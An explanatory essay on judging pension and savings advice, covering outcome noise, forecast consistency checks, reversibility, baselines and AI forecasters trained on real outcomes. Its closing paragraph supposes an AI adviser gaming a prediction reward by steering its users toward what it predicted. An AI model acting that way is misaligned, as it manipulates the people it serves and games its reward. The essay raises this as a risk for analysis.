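Paying advisers for outcomes is harder than studying those outcomes, because many other things affect a client's income at seventy. Suppose good advice adds £20,000 to a client's savings, and everything else, from divorces to stock markets, makes savings vary with a standard deviation of £100,000. A client of the good adviser then has only a 56% chance of ending up with more than a client of an adviser who adds nothing. For the good adviser's clients to have higher average savings 95% of the time, each adviser would need about 135 clients with independent results. Even then, clients may have changed advisers, and nobody can say exactly how much each adviser contributed to the result.

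Delay also weakens the reward. A promise of £1,000 in thirty years is worth about £215 today to someone who values money 5% less for each year it is delayed. An adviser near the end of her career may expect never to collect it.

Rewarding an adviser for outcomes also gives her a reason to influence events. Paying her for accurate forecasts doesn't remove this problem, even under a rule that rewards honest forecasts, such as the Brier score. If she puts the chance of an event at 50%, her score will be 0.25 (lower is better), but she can reduce it to zero by forecasting 0% or 100% and making sure she is right. For example, she could forecast with certainty that a client won't be working at 60, then persuade the client to retire at 58. She would get a perfect score even if retiring didn't suit the client.

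A firm can reduce this incentive by having one person give the advice and another forecast its result, as long as the forecaster has no contact with the client. It can also use outcomes to evaluate its methods without basing individual advisers' pay on those outcomes, but then the advisers have less reason to care about them.

### Rating what reviewers can check now

Reviewers can avoid some guesswork by splitting a plan into parts and rating those they can verify. They can start by asking the adviser for probabilities, such as the chance that the client's savings will last until she is 90. Probabilities must be consistent with each other, so reviewers can ask related questions and check the answers for contradictions straight away.

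*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses this idea to test AI models. The table applies four of its checks to a pension plan.

| Check | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 70% that savings last to 90, 50% that they run out before then |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words gets the same answer | 30% that savings run out before 90, 40% that nothing is left by her 90th birthday |
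| Consequence | If one event guarantees another, it can't be more likely | 60% that savings last to 90, 50% that they last to 85 |
| And/or | The chances of two events add up to the chance of either plus the chance of both | 50% for high inflation, 40% for poor returns, 70% for either, 30% for both |

A failed check proves there is an error before the outcome is known. In the first row the chances add up to 120%, so whatever the true probability is, at least one answer is wrong by 10 points or more. Passing is weak evidence that the answers are accurate, because an adviser who assumes that shares will return 7% a year can calculate every probability from that assumption without contradicting herself, even if the true figure is 4%.

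Checking near-term predictions can reveal some of these errors. A thirty-year plan includes assumptions about the next year, such as how much the client will save, what she will pay in fees and whether she will keep her job. If the plan assumes that she will save £500 a month and she saves £200, the adviser can correct it after a year instead of thirty. Returns are much less useful. If annual share returns have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average of five years' returns has a standard error of almost 7 points, which is too large to distinguish an assumed return of 7% from one of 4%.

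A reviewer can also judge from a plan's exit terms how easily the client could change course, without knowing how the plan will turn out. Suppose a plan is equally likely to leave her £40,000 better or worse off than the alternative. If she can never leave it, its average gain is zero. If she will know after five years how it is going, and can then switch at a total cost of £10,000, the average gain is £15,000 (half of £40,000 minus half of £10,000). By this standard, giving up a guaranteed pension deserved extra suspicion, because members generally could not get it back.

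Reversibility has drawbacks, though. Money that a client can withdraw at any time may earn less, and a client who can easily leave a sound plan may do so in the first bad year. Reversibility also helps little if the client doesn't find out that the plan is failing until it is too late to switch.

Comparing the plan with a baseline keeps the reviewer from crediting the adviser with what would have happened anyway. The reviewer can ask how much more the client should get from the plan than from keeping her present pension or putting the same money in a cheap fund. If the cheap fund would also produce almost all of the projected £400,000, the reviewer only has to judge whether the small remainder justifies the fee.

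### Training AI forecasters on real outcomes

AI developers can replace some human ratings with actual outcomes when the questions resolve quickly. Researchers now train language models on large sets of forecasting questions, many written by other AI models, and reward the models for accurate and well-calibrated answers. In a test on events from May to August 2025, this kind of training made a model with 8 billion parameters competitive with much larger ones. It also made the model's long-term predictions more consistent with one another, but the test could not show whether they were more accurate.

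A model trained this way has learned from events months away, so using it to judge a thirty-year plan means assuming that short-term accuracy carries over to the long term, as we would when trusting a human forecaster with a good short-term record. The model may still be useful for the near-term predictions that a plan implies, where its developers can keep checking its accuracy.

Such a model also has little power over the events it forecasts. A prediction made during training doesn't move the price of oil, for example. But if developers rewarded an AI adviser for correctly predicting what its own users would do, it could improve its score by steering them toward what it predicted, because users act on what it tells them.
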